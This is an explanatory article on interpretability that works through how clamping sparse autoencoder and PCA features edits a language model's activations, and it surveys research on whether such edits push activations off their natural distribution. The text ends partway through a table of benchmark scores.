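# Why clamping the features of sparse autoencoders and PCA can push a model's activations off their natural distribution

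## How activations are decomposed, clamped and put back

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. Interpretability research tries to break these lists into parts that a person can recognise. Two common tools for this are principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method, and the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network trained for the purpose. Both rewrite a list as a weighted sum of fixed directions, and researchers hope that some of these directions stand for concepts, such as a bridge or a refusal. To test a direction, they often *clamp* it, which means setting its amount to a chosen value while the model runs, and see how the text changes.

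Moderate clamps can change a model's text as intended, but strong ones often produce repetition or nonsense. One explanation is that a strong clamp puts the model into an internal state that no ordinary text would produce. Researchers disagree about whether this explanation is right and, if it is, what causes the problem. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing exactly what a clamp does to the model's activations.

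### Activations and the residual stream

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes them in a way that much later work has adopted. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as a point in a space of many dimensions. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. The running total, which is the starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far, is called the *residual stream*. An *activation* is the vector a model holds at one layer for one token. In the residual stream, it has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

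The layers communicate only through this stream, so an edit at one layer reaches every layer above it and persists unless a later layer cancels it. Attention layers, which carry information from one token to another, can also spread the edit to later tokens. Elhage and colleagues point out that the axes of the space have no special status, because rotating the whole space and the model's weights to match leaves the model's behavior exactly the same. The 57th number in an activation is therefore unlikely to mean much by itself, so researchers look for directions instead.

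### The linear representation hypothesis

The search for directions assumes the *linear representation hypothesis*, the claim that models encode concepts as directions in activation space. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), the hypothesis is that a layer represents a set of features as a weighted sum of vectors, one per feature. A *feature* here is a direction that stands for a concept, with a number for how strongly the concept is present.

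In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah argued that the usual statement of the linear representation hypothesis combines two claims. The first is that each feature occupies a single direction. The second is that features add and scale, so two concepts together are represented by the sum of their vectors, and a stronger concept by a longer vector in the same direction. Olah considered the second claim more fundamental. It could still hold if some features turn out to need several dimensions, such as a representation of weekdays in which midnight on Tuesday lies between Tuesday and Wednesday.

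If a vector's length encodes the strength of a concept, then a clamp that lengthens the vector should strengthen that same concept. This hypothesis sets no upper limit on the length, though a real model may well have one.

### What PCA computes

Take a large set of activations and compute their mean, m. PCA finds the direction w₁ along which the activations vary most, then the direction w₂, perpendicular to w₁, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. Each direction has length one. In a space of n dimensions, any activation x then equals

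x = m + a₁(x)w₁ + a₂(x)w₂ + … + aₙ(x)wₙ, where aₖ(x) = wₖ · (x − m).

The dot stands for the dot product, which here measures how far x − m extends along wₖ. The sum is exact when it includes all n directions, but in practice researchers keep the first few and treat the rest as a remainder. *Distributed Principal Component Analysis for Wireless Sensor Networks*, an engineering paper, gives the standard derivation showing that the directions that leave the smallest mean squared remainder are the leading eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix. Apart from subtracting the mean, every step is linear, so doubling x − m doubles every coordinate.

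### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but a language model seems to represent far more than a few thousand concepts. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, a model could represent more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular to each other, since a high-dimensional space has a huge number of these. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) took this and the linear representation hypothesis as its starting point. It describes SAEs trained at the AI company Anthropic on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's production models.

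An SAE writes an activation as

x = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + e(x).

Here b is a constant vector (the bias), d₁, d₂ and so on are directions from a large learned dictionary, and fᵢ(x) is the amount of feature i in x. All the terms except the last sum to the reconstruction, x̂, and the last term, e(x), is the *reconstruction error*, the part of x that x̂ leaves out.

The amounts come from the SAE's encoder. In the design that Templeton and colleagues used, it computes

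fᵢ(x) = ReLU(uᵢ · x + βᵢ),

where uᵢ and βᵢ are learned and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. Training minimises the average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …), with the dictionary directions rescaled to length one. The left part rewards accurate reconstruction. The right part charges for every unit of feature the SAE uses, and λ sets the price, so training favours explanations with few active features.

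Their three SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% could be in the error term. Other SAEs enforce sparsity differently. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) used a dictionary of 24,576 features for Microsoft's small model Phi-3 Mini and kept only the 32 most active on each token. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used the Gemma Scope SAEs on Google's Gemma 2. These set a feature to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.

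All these designs pair a nonlinear encoder with a linear decoder. The encoder's nonlinearity sets most features to zero on any given token. The decoder only computes a weighted sum, so it will turn any list of feature values into a vector, including lists the encoder would never output.

### The clamp, step by step

Templeton and colleagues describe a clamping procedure that Jørgensen and Hansen later adopted. To clamp feature i to a value c:

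1. Run the model up to the layer on which the SAE was trained, and take the activation x.
2. Encode x to get the amounts f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on.
3. Decode them to get the reconstruction x̂, and store the error e = x − x̂.
4. Overwrite fᵢ(x) with c and leave the other amounts alone.
5. Decode the altered list to get a new reconstruction, x̂′.
6. Add the stored error back and let the later layers continue from x̂′ + e.

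The procedure repeats at every token position. It looks elaborate, but most of it cancels. The two reconstructions share the bias and every feature except the clamped one, so

x̂′ − x̂ = (c − fᵢ(x))dᵢ.

Since e = x − x̂, the activation that the later layers receive is

x′ = x̂′ + e = x + (x̂′ − x̂) = x + (c − fᵢ(x))dᵢ.

A clamp therefore adds a multiple of one fixed direction to the activation. The other features and the error cancel out of this edit, however large the error is. The edit depends on the encoder only through fᵢ(x), so its size varies from token to token. If the feature is inactive, the edit has size c. If fᵢ(x) already equals c, the clamp changes nothing, and if it exceeds c, the clamp lowers it to c.

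The cancellation depends on step 6, which O'Brien and colleagues treat as optional. Without it, the later layers receive x + (c − fᵢ(x))dᵢ − e, so clamping a feature to the value it already has still changes the activation. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, replaced the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with SAE reconstructions, without clamping any features, and the model's prediction loss rose by about 0.2. O'Brien and colleagues found that the same substitution left Phi-3 Mini's benchmark scores largely unaffected, but benchmark scores can stay the same while a model's token-by-token predictions get worse. When a clamp fails in an experiment that leaves the error out, the reconstruction may be partly responsible.

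The same algebra applies to PCA. Forcing coordinate k to c gives x + (c − aₖ(x))wₖ, and because the directions are perpendicular, every other coordinate keeps its value. Some PCA edits are gentler than a clamp on one coordinate because they move several coordinates together and base their targets on real activations. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) makes such edits at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, where an activation has 4,096 numbers. It groups activations by a continuous label such as temperature or hue, finds the average of each group in PCA coordinates, and marks evenly spaced points between neighbouring averages. For each point, it converts the displacement from the overall mean back to the full space and adds it to the activation of a prompt near the middle of the range.

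### A small example

Suppose activations have only two dimensions, and an SAE has no bias and three features, with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). Feature 1 reaches a maximum of 2 on ordinary text, and an experimenter clamps it to five times that, 10. The table shows the procedure for two tokens.

| Step | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation x | (3.1, 4.2) | (2.2, 0.9) |
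| Amounts f₁, f₂, f₃ | 0, 0, 5 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Reconstruction x̂ | (3, 4) | (2, 1) |
| Error e | (0.1, 0.2) | (0.2, −0.1) |
| Amounts after the overwrite | 10, 0, 5 | 10, 1, 0 |
| New reconstruction x̂′ | (13, 4) | (10, 1) |
| Edited activation x̂′ + e | (13.1, 4.2) | (10.2, 0.9) |
| Change from x | (10, 0) | (8, 0) |

Matching the formula, the edit is 10 units on token A, where feature 1 was inactive, and 8 on token B, where it was already at 2. The activation on A lengthens from 5.2 to 13.8, and the one on B from 2.4 to 10.2. The angle between them shrinks from 31 degrees to 13 because the same large component now dominates both.

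The example also shows a difference from PCA. The new reconstruction for token A, (13, 4), equals 10d₁ + 5d₃, as the experimenter intended, but it also equals 13d₁ + 4d₂. When dictionary directions are not perpendicular, the same point can have more than one decomposition, so an encoder run on the edited activation might well report a different set of features from the one the experimenter chose.

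### Clamping, adding and capping

*Additive steering* is simpler than clamping. It multiplies a vector v by a fixed number λ and adds the result to the activation at every token position. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) defines steering this way. The vector is often the average activation on one set of prompts minus the average on a contrasting set, which doesn't require an SAE.

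At high strength, the two methods make nearly the same edit. If M is the largest value a feature reaches on ordinary text, clamping it to 10M raises it by between 9M and 10M on any ordinary token. The increase is usually exactly 10M, because SAE features are zero on most tokens. Evidence about one method is therefore relevant to the other, at least when both use the same direction.

A clamp can also be much milder. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes *activation capping*, which works on a direction associated with a chat model's default assistant character. The researchers measured how far activations normally extend along this direction across 912,000 responses, then set a floor within that range. Capping raises any activation below the floor up to it and leaves the rest unchanged. This is still a clamp in that it overwrites the amount of one direction, but it writes a value that the model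 regularly produces, whereas much SAE steering goes well past the normal range.

### How strong a clamp has to be

Papers report intervention strength in different units, so the numbers alone are misleading. Templeton and colleagues state theirs as multiples of the feature's maximum over the SAE's training data. O'Brien and colleagues clamped a refusal feature to 10 and 12, and Jørgensen and Hansen tried values from 100 to 575, but these are raw feature values, whose scale depends on the SAE. Luo and colleagues set strength relative to the average norm, or length, of an activation, and observed that the steering vector often needs to be at least as long as the activation. An edit of that size is drastic, since adding a perpendicular vector of equal length turns an activation by 45 degrees and makes it about 40% longer.

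The question of why such strengths are necessary dates back to *Scaling Monosemanticity*. In its best-known example, when a feature that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge was clamped to 10 times its maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Clamping a feature for code errors to 3 times its maximum led the model to invent an error message for a correct program, and clamping it to −5 times its maximum led the model to ignore a real bug. The encoder can never output a negative value, but the decoder handles one by subtracting the feature's direction.

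Templeton and colleagues report in a methods appendix that they typically had to clamp features to values outside the range observed on the training data to get interesting results. The strength needed varied by feature, and they usually used values between −10 and 10 times the observed maximum. At extremes such as ±100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

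Templeton and colleagues also suspected that clamps need such high values because of *co-activation*, the tendency of related features to appear together in ordinary text. A passage about the Golden Gate Bridge would presumably also activate features for San Francisco, suspension bridges and tourism. A clamp changes one feature and leaves the related ones where they were, so the experimenter may have to raise that feature far above its normal level to get a comparable effect. Their paper reports no test of this explanation. If it is right, an effective clamp is unnatural in two ways, because one feature is far too high and the features that usually accompany it are missing.

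These observations come from one 2024 model, with hand-picked features and strengths that the researchers adjusted by eye. For seven concepts where feature steering had worked, the same team also built ordinary steering vectors from a handful of example texts. Only two of the seven vectors steered about as well as the features did, and these vectors also led to nonsense when the multiplier was too large. Steering at high strength can therefore break down even when the direction doesn't come from an SAE. Later experiments have also used large multipliers, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites some that multiplied feature values by as much as 15.

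### "Off-distribution" and the "activation manifold"

*Natural activations* are those a model produces on ordinary text with no intervention. An edited activation should not count as off-distribution just because no prompt would produce exactly that vector. Almost every edit would meet that definition, so it could not help explain why some edits work and others produce gibberish. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* proves that, for a random steering vector and a realistically initialised model, the probability that any other prompt reproduces a steered activation is zero, and extends the property to trained models. Prompts are strings from a finite vocabulary, so their activations are separate points in a continuous space, and a random shift of any size will almost surely miss them all.

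*Off-distribution* should therefore mean that an activation lies where natural activations occur very rarely or never. This is a matter of degree, and it depends on which texts count as ordinary. For clamping, the relevant distribution is the model's own, which can differ from the SAE's training data. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text alone, so activations from images were far outside that data, yet the model produced them naturally and the features responded to them sensibly. Context also matters, since an activation that is common in travel writing may be very strange in the middle of a recipe.

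Nobody can list all natural activations, so researchers compare samples. Grant and colleagues measured how much movement it would take to turn a sample of natural activations into a sample of edited ones, and compared natural activations with themselves as a baseline. A large distance shows that the samples differ, but not whether the difference harms the model's output.

The *activation manifold* is the thin, possibly curved region where natural activations lie. In mathematics, a manifold is a space that looks flat from close up, as the surface of the Earth does. Writers on language models use the word more loosely, and the manifold in their arguments is usually an approximation that another model has learned or an idealised shape, such as the filled disc in one proof by Grant and colleagues. An edit can move an activation off the manifold even if the natural activations all lie on a flat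 sheet. In the example above, feature 1 never exceeded 2, so an activation with 10 units of it is off-distribution.

### Three explanations of failed clamps

Researchers who agree on this arithmetic draw different conclusions from it. Luo and colleagues and *Curveball Steering* (2026) blame the linear description itself, because it permits activations that the model never produces, so an edit can corrupt the model's state. Jørgensen and Hansen defend the directions and attribute much of SAE steering's poor performance to badly chosen features and to strengths that experimenters did not set separately for each feature. Grant and colleagues accept that interventions commonly take activations off their distribution but argue that this is often harmless, depending on what later layers do with the difference and what the experimenter wants to conclude.

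## The argument that clamping takes activations off their distribution

Under the linear representation hypothesis, every natural activation is a sum of features, but a sum of features isn't necessarily a natural activation. Clamping comes close to assuming that it is, because the experimenter picks a sum that the decoder can express and passes it to the later layers as if the model had produced it. For example, PCA with all n directions can express every point in the space, so its formula fits a list of random numbers as well as it fits a real activation.

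Luo and colleagues argue that because of this gap, PCA, SAEs and similar methods are prone to producing corrupted activations, which make the model's text less fluent. They also argue that the risk grows with the strength of the edit. Grant and colleagues raise the related concern that interpretability researchers who edit an activation to learn what it encodes assume the edited state is realistic for the model, often without checking.

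At its strongest, the argument has four steps:

1. Training adjusts the later layers only on activations that the earlier layers produce, so it does not directly fix how they respond to anything else.
2. Natural activations fill only a small part of what the linear description can express.
3. A clamp picks a point from the larger set without regard to the smaller one, and a strong clamp picks a point far away.
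4. The later layers then respond in ways that training never shaped, and the result can be repetition or nonsense.

Steps 2 and 3 concern where edited activations lie, which researchers can check without reading the model's text. Step 4 needs separate evidence, because Grant and colleagues show that an activation can leave its distribution harmlessly. Some papers assume the whole argument. For example, *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that a larger steering factor moves activations further off the manifold and makes the model's later processing less reliable.

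In this debate, "linear" covers three assumptions: that a concept keeps the same direction at every strength, that an experimenter can set features independently, and that any value of a feature is valid. Each can fail while the other two hold or nearly hold, and each failure needs a different remedy.

### The same direction at every strength

Suppose natural activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, centred on zero, and the concept is the position on the circle, like the time on a clock face. The horizontal and vertical coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so PCA can use any perpendicular pair of directions, including these two.

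If an activation is at the top of the circle, (0, 1), clamping its first coordinate to 1 moves it to (1, 1), because the second coordinate stays at 1. The clamped value is natural, since the circle reaches it at (1, 0). But the point (1, 1) is 1.41 from the centre, while every natural activation is exactly 1 from it.

To stay on the circle, the second coordinate has to fall as the first one rises. The circle runs horizontally at (0, 1) and vertically at (1, 0), so the direction along it turns by 90 degrees between those points, while the clamp keeps moving the point in the original direction. This hardly matters for a small edit. Clamping the first coordinate to 0.1 gives a point 1.005 from the centre, and for small steps the distance from the circle grows with the square of the step. Weak edits along a straight line can therefore stay close to a curved region even when stronger edits in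 the same direction move far from it.

Correlations don't reveal this problem. If the first coordinate is 1, the second must be 0, so the two are strongly dependent, but their correlation is zero because the upper and lower halves of the circle cancel out. PCA removes correlations but not other kinds of dependence. Real models may contain such loops. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites circular representations in Mistral and Llama models, and *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that straight-line edits during weekday arithmetic gave outputs unlike the model's natural ones.

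### Features that move together

A clamp can also leave the distribution when nothing is curved. Take two features that each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a joint bell-shaped distribution and a correlation of 0.9. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how unusual a pair of values is, in standard deviations, after allowing for the correlation. For values a and b and correlation ρ, it is D, where

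D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²).

If an experimenter sets the first feature to 3 and leaves the second at 0, then D² = 9/0.19 = 47.4, and D is 6.9. If the second feature instead rises to 2.7, its average value when the first is 3, then D² = 1.71/0.19 = 9, and D is 3.0. The probability density at the first point is about 200 million times lower than at the second.

Most of the squared distance of 47.4 comes from the feature that the experimenter did not clamp. The clamped feature contributes 9. The second feature contributes the other 38.4 because it is 6.2 standard deviations below its expected value, given the value of the first. This example quantifies the co-activation problem that Templeton and colleagues suspected with their own large clamps. If the clamped feature had five such companions, each with a correlation of 0.9 to it and independent of one another given its value, leaving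 all five at 0 would give a distance of 14.2.

The argument weakens quickly as correlations fall. With one companion and a correlation of 0.3, the distance is 3.1, barely above 3.0. How much this failure matters therefore depends on how strongly real features are correlated.

PCA works better than an SAE in this example. Its directions would run along the two diagonals, (1, 1) and (1, −1), so moving along the first raises both features together. If the distribution is Gaussian, uncorrelated coordinates are also independent, and clamping to 3 standard deviations along the first diagonal gives a distance of 3.0 when the other coordinate is at its mean. SAE training has no similar safeguard. Its sparsity penalty adds the same amount for a unit of a feature whichever other features are active, so the SAE doesn't learn from the penalty which features belong together.

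There is some evidence that the SAE features in real activations depend on which other features are active. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tested whether real activations behave like arbitrary combinations of features. They took an activation from an early layer of GPT-2 small, replaced each active feature with another that was about equally common, kept the feature strengths the same, and decoded the result. This synthetic activation had a realistic number of features at realistic strengths, but in an arbitrary combination. In a second version, they chose the replacements to reproduce the angles between the strongest feature and the others.

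They then moved real activations towards various targets in small steps of equal length and recorded the step at which the final layer's activation changed fastest. An earlier step means that the model is more sensitive to that direction.

| Target | Average step of fastest change |
|---|---|
| Another real activation | 41.1 |
| Synthetic, with angles matched | 43.5 |
| Synthetic, arbitrary combination | 49.6 |
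| Random point with the mean and covariance of real activations | 52.5 |

Arbitrary combinations were more like random points than real activations, and matching the angles removed most of the difference. But part of the gap between the two synthetic versions was due to distance. The arbitrary combinations lay further from the starting points, which delays the change, and the gap shrank when Giglemiani and colleagues scaled the steps to the distance.

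Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, identify another weakness in tests of this kind. Moving an activation towards a target also subtracts the original activation, and this subtraction has a large effect. When they used directions without it, the difference between real and random targets nearly disappeared.

This criticism applies less to a further experiment by Giglemiani and colleagues, because they varied the starting point and always moved towards random activations. Real activations sit on activation plateaus, regions where small changes barely affect the later layers. The plateaus around synthetic activations were weaker, even with the angles matched, so the synthetic activations still lacked some property of real combinations.

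*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that, in ordinary text, adding an adjective to a noun can switch off many of the SAE features that were active for the noun alone. The model may therefore remove some features when a text adds a concept naturally, whereas a clamp that adds the same concept leaves those features in place.

### Values beyond the observed range

Suppose the linear description is exactly true, so every feature has one fixed direction and all features vary independently. Clamping a feature can still push activations off their distribution if the value is too high.

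How rare such a value is depends on the tail of the feature's distribution. Suppose the tail is exponential, so that each equal increase in the value makes it rarer by the same factor, and one active token in a million exceeds the observed maximum. Then one in 10¹² would exceed twice the maximum, and one in 10⁶⁰ would exceed ten times the maximum, which is more tokens than any model will ever process. With a much heavier tail, in which doubling a value makes it eight times rarer, ten times the maximum is still a thousand times rarer than the maximum.

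Activations can naturally extend somewhat further along a feature's direction than the feature's observed maximum, for two reasons. First, Templeton and colleagues note that their training penalty causes *shrinkage*, meaning that the SAE systematically underestimates how strongly features are active, so a feature's true range extends somewhat beyond the recorded one. Second, other features partly share the feature's direction and can add to the activation along it. In the earlier two-dimensional example, feature 1 never exceeded 2, yet token A reached 3.1 along d₁ with feature 1 inactive. These effects could justify a clamp slightly above the observed maximum, but hardly one at ten times the maximum.

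This is the most certain of the three failures, since it doesn't depend on curvature or correlation. It is also the least damaging to the linear description, because someone who accepts that description can acknowledge the failure and recommend clamping to smaller values. That reply doesn't address the circle or the correlated pair, where the clamped values, 1 and 3 standard deviations, both occur naturally.

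### Which shapes survive a clamp

Grant and colleagues show how general the problem is for values within the natural range by proving a result about *coordinate patching*, which builds a new activation by taking some coordinates from one natural activation and the rest from another. When the axes are the PCA directions, the simplest case is clamping one coordinate to a value seen in another natural activation.

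Let M be the region where natural activations lie, and let Iₖ be the set of values that coordinate k takes somewhere in M. Call M *closed* if patching any two of its points always gives another point in M. The theorem is that M is closed exactly when it contains every combination of the values its coordinates take, which in symbols is

M = I₁ × I₂ × … × Iₙ.

Half of the proof is immediate. A patch is one combination of these values, so if M contains them all, no patch can leave it. For the other half, suppose that M is closed and choose any combination (t₁, t₂, …, tₙ), with each tₖ taken from Iₖ. By the definition of Iₖ, some point in M has tₖ as its coordinate k. Call that point hₖ. Then:

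1. Start at h₁, which lies in M and has t₁ as its first coordinate.
2. Replace its second coordinate with the one from h₂. Because M is closed, the new point is also in M, and it begins with t₁, t₂.
3. Go on in the same way through the remaining coordinates. Every replacement stays inside M, and the last one produces the chosen combination.

So M contains every combination, which completes the proof. Each step replaces a single coordinate, so if a region isn't closed, some clamp on one coordinate moves a point out of it.

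If M is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, it passes this test only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Balls, ellipsoids and tilted boxes fail. For example, a filled disc of radius 1 centered at the origin contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), but patching the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Some regions that aren't convex also pass, such as the four corners of an upright rectangle or any other complete grid.

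A tilted rectangle fails with one pair of axes and passes with another, so a defender of linear methods can answer that the researcher chose the wrong directions. That answer doesn't work for a disc, because a disc fails with every pair of axes.

The theorem guarantees at least one bad patch, but how common bad patches are depends on the shape of the region that activations occupy. If activations filled the disc evenly, only about 10% of patches between two random points would leave it, but almost all patches between points on the thin circle would leave the circle. The case against clamping is therefore much stronger if natural activations form a thin shell or sheet than if they form a solid region with rounded corners.

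The theorem doesn't deal with probability either. A bell-shaped distribution has no edge, so every combination of values is possible and the distribution passes the test. The correlated pair above had this kind of distribution, but clamping still produced a very improbable point. The theorem also assumes that patched values come from natural activations, so clamping a feature beyond its observed range can move activations outside even a perfect box.

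SAEs have more features than the activation space has dimensions, so the argument needs another step. The theorem can apply to lists of feature values instead of activations. With O'Brien and colleagues' limit of 32 active features per token, clamping an inactive feature to a positive value gives a list with 33, so the set of natural lists is not closed under clamping. But this doesn't prove that the resulting activation is impossible, because different lists can decode to the same activation.

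### Evidence from reconstructions

Whether real edits leave the distribution is a question for measurement. Grant and colleagues compared samples by the movement needed to turn one into the other, the *earth mover's distance*, for three kinds of intervention:

- For mean-difference edits, they added or subtracted the difference between two average activations in Llama 3 8B Instruct, using 100 contexts and four token positions at each layer.
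- For SAEs, they passed activations from layer 25 of the same model through an encoder and decoder and compared the output with 2,000 natural activations.
- For *distributed alignment search*, they used a method that learns a rotation of the space and then swaps the part that should carry one variable from one run of the model into another. This comparison used 1,000 natural activations.

All three gave distances above the natural baseline, including the mean-difference edits, which reliably change the model's behaviour. Grant and colleagues also tested alignment search on artificial data in which they knew the relevant dimensions. The edits produced the intended answer 99.7% of the time, with an earth mover's distance of 0.032 along those dimensions, so an edit can succeed even when it takes activations off their distribution. A version trained to stay close to natural activations reduced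 the distance to 0.007 and was just as accurate.

However, the SAE result has little to do with clamping. Grant and colleagues measured the gap between activations and their SAE reconstructions, without changing any feature values. A standard clamp adds this reconstruction error back, so the result matters only for clamps that leave it out. The same limit applies to Luo and colleagues' comparison, in which SAE reconstructions were roughly three to nine times as far from real activations as a second real sample was.

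In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small either with their SAE reconstructions or with random points at the same distance from the original activations. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the model's next-token probabilities about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. Taken at face value, this suggests that SAE errors push activations in unusually harmful directions.

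Lee and Heimersheim reproduced the result but objected to the comparison with random steps. Natural activations vary a lot along some directions and very little along others, while a random step spreads evenly across all of them, so much of it goes in directions in which natural activations hardly vary. As a fairer baseline, they took the difference between two activations, either real ones or random ones with the same mean and covariance, and moved the same distance along it. These steps generally disturbed the predictions about as much as the SAE errors did, though the match was close at layer 6 and varied considerably at other layers. Engels and colleagues later wrote that the anomaly disappears under the new baseline, a little stronger claim than these uneven results support.

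Engels and colleagues also found that SAE errors are partly predictable from the activation. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, a linear function of the activation predicted 70% to 95% of the variation in the size of the error, and between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error itself, depending on the SAE. Larger and smaller SAEs mostly did poorly on the same passages. SAEs therefore systematically leave out some parts of the activation, and any experiment that runs on reconstructions leaves them out too.

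The exchange between Gurnee and his critics also suggests that the size of the change in a model's output is a poor measure of how far an activation has left its distribution. A random step goes mostly in directions where natural activations barely vary, so it probably ends up somewhere less natural than a step of the same length between two real activations, yet it changes the output less. A large change in output may only mean that the edit moved along directions the model uses heavily.

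### Measurements of steered activations

A direct test would clamp SAE features at the strengths researchers use and compare the resulting activations with a large sample of natural ones. Three papers from 2026 report tests that are close to this one but not the same.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, added multiples of SAE feature directions to the residual stream, which amounts to clamping whenever the feature is inactive. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, activations had an average norm of 1,577 on the prompts and about 840 on the text the model generated. With a push of 1,000 units, the edited activations were on average about one and a half times as long as the originals and pointed about 50 degrees away from them (a cosine of 0.64). A perpendicular push of 1,000 on an activation of length 840 gives almost exactly these figures.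 The same multiplier therefore changes a short activation proportionally much more than a long one.

These numbers show that the edit was big, but they compare each activation only with itself before the edit. Two natural activations can also be far apart. In GPT-2 small, Giglemiani and colleagues found an average cosine of about 0.42 between pairs of real activations at an early layer, measured from the SAE's constant vector. This cosine isn't directly comparable with the one for the edit, because the models and reference points differ. Still, turning an activation by 50 degrees doesn't by itself make it unnatural, because that also depends on where the activation ends up.

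*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) does use a natural reference, expressing an activation's position along the steering direction in standard deviations relative to activations associated with the desired trait. Under additive steering with a fixed multiplier, this figure kept rising as the multiplier grew. Under two alternative methods it rose only slightly, staying orders of magnitude below the additive level when steering for compassion and at about a third of it when steering for honesty. This suggests that overshooting depends on the method and isn't inevitable when steering. Because the measure covers only one direction, it helps show whether a value is too high but can't detect missing companion features or a departure from a curve.

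*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* backs up its proof about exact matches with a search for nearby natural activations. Three models with between 0.5 and 1 billion parameters were steered either away from refusing harmful requests or towards an "evil" persona. At each position in a prompt, the search tried every token in the vocabulary and compared the resulting activation with the target. It recovered the original prompt from unsteered activations at a distance of almost zero, but failed at the first token for steered activations on every prompt and model.

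Even at high strength, the nearest match to a steered activation was still usually the token actually in the prompt. Steering had moved the activation into an empty area without bringing it closer to any other token's activation. The search covered only single-token alternatives after a fixed opening, so a quite different text could produce a closer natural activation.

The same paper also tested whether prompting could reach the steered state, using up to 64 examples of compliance with harmful requests before the test request. With 32 or 64 examples, the model often complied, as it did under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew. The model can evidently reach similar behaviour naturally, with activations that differ from those produced by steering.

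Running an SAE's encoder on the vector an experimenter adds, or on the activations that result, can be a misleading way to assess the intervention. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) took a steering vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, from the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and passed it through an SAE. The two most active features had values of 95.0 and 36.3. When they encoded a vector of zeros, the same two features were the most active, at 89.1 and 35.9.

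This happens because steering vectors lie outside the distribution of inputs the SAE is designed to handle. A steering vector is much shorter than an activation, so the encoder's constants outweigh its content. It also lacks the default components that natural activations contain whatever the text, which the encoder's constants exist partly to cancel. The constant for the top feature, for example, is 86.2, and it offsets a strongly negative component that random prompts share. A steering vector is a difference between averages, so these components cancel out, and rescaling the vector doesn't restore them.

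The encoder also cannot output negative amounts of a feature. Of the features that were active on the prompts used to build the vector, 51.2% were more active on the prompts showing the opposite of the desired behaviour, so the vector should contain negative amounts of them. The encoder may also activate a different feature in their place. One pair of features had a cosine similarity of −0.82, so subtracting one made the encoder activate the other, although the second feature was rarely active on either kind of prompt.

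Mayne and colleagues studied steering vectors on their own. Their result shows that an encoder can return a plausible list of features for a kind of input it wasn't trained on, so such a list doesn't prove that a clamped activation is natural. The result doesn't show that an activation with a steering vector added to it is off-distribution, because that activation keeps its default components.

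## The view that linear directions are sound and the choice of feature is at fault

A clamp can fail without damaging the model's state. If a feature doesn't cause the behaviour its label describes, clamping it won't produce that behaviour at any strength, and raising the strength further will eventually make the model produce nonsense. On this view, concepts are directions, and researchers have been choosing the wrong ones or clamping them too strongly.

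Defenders of this view point to three faults in ordinary SAE steering, all of which an experimenter could correct while still steering with fixed directions. Feature labels usually describe the text that activates a feature, which may differ from the feature's effect on the output. Dictionary directions overlap, so an edit along one also moves the activation along others. Features also need different steering strengths, so a single setting is too weak for some and too strong for others.

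### How SAE features scored on AxBench

Much of the debate concerns *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compared twelve ways of getting a model to work a given concept into its answers. It used the chat versions of Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, at two layers each. The concepts, 500 for each layer, came from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue that gives machine-written labels to SAE features, so every concept had a feature that was supposed to represent it. Methods that need training data were given 144 example responses per concept, half of which contained the concept.

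The test used ten everyday instructions per concept. For the steering methods, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths, chose the best one for each concept on five of the instructions, and reported results on the other five. They steered with SAE features by adding the direction, not by clamping, and set the strength in multiples of the feature's observed maximum. A language model then rated each response 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (C), for following the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

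score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

which is zero if any rating is zero. A response rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but one rated 2, 2 and 0 scores nothing. The table gives average scores for seven of the methods.

| Method | What it does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds a written instruction to include the concept | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes a small set of extra weights | 0.615 |
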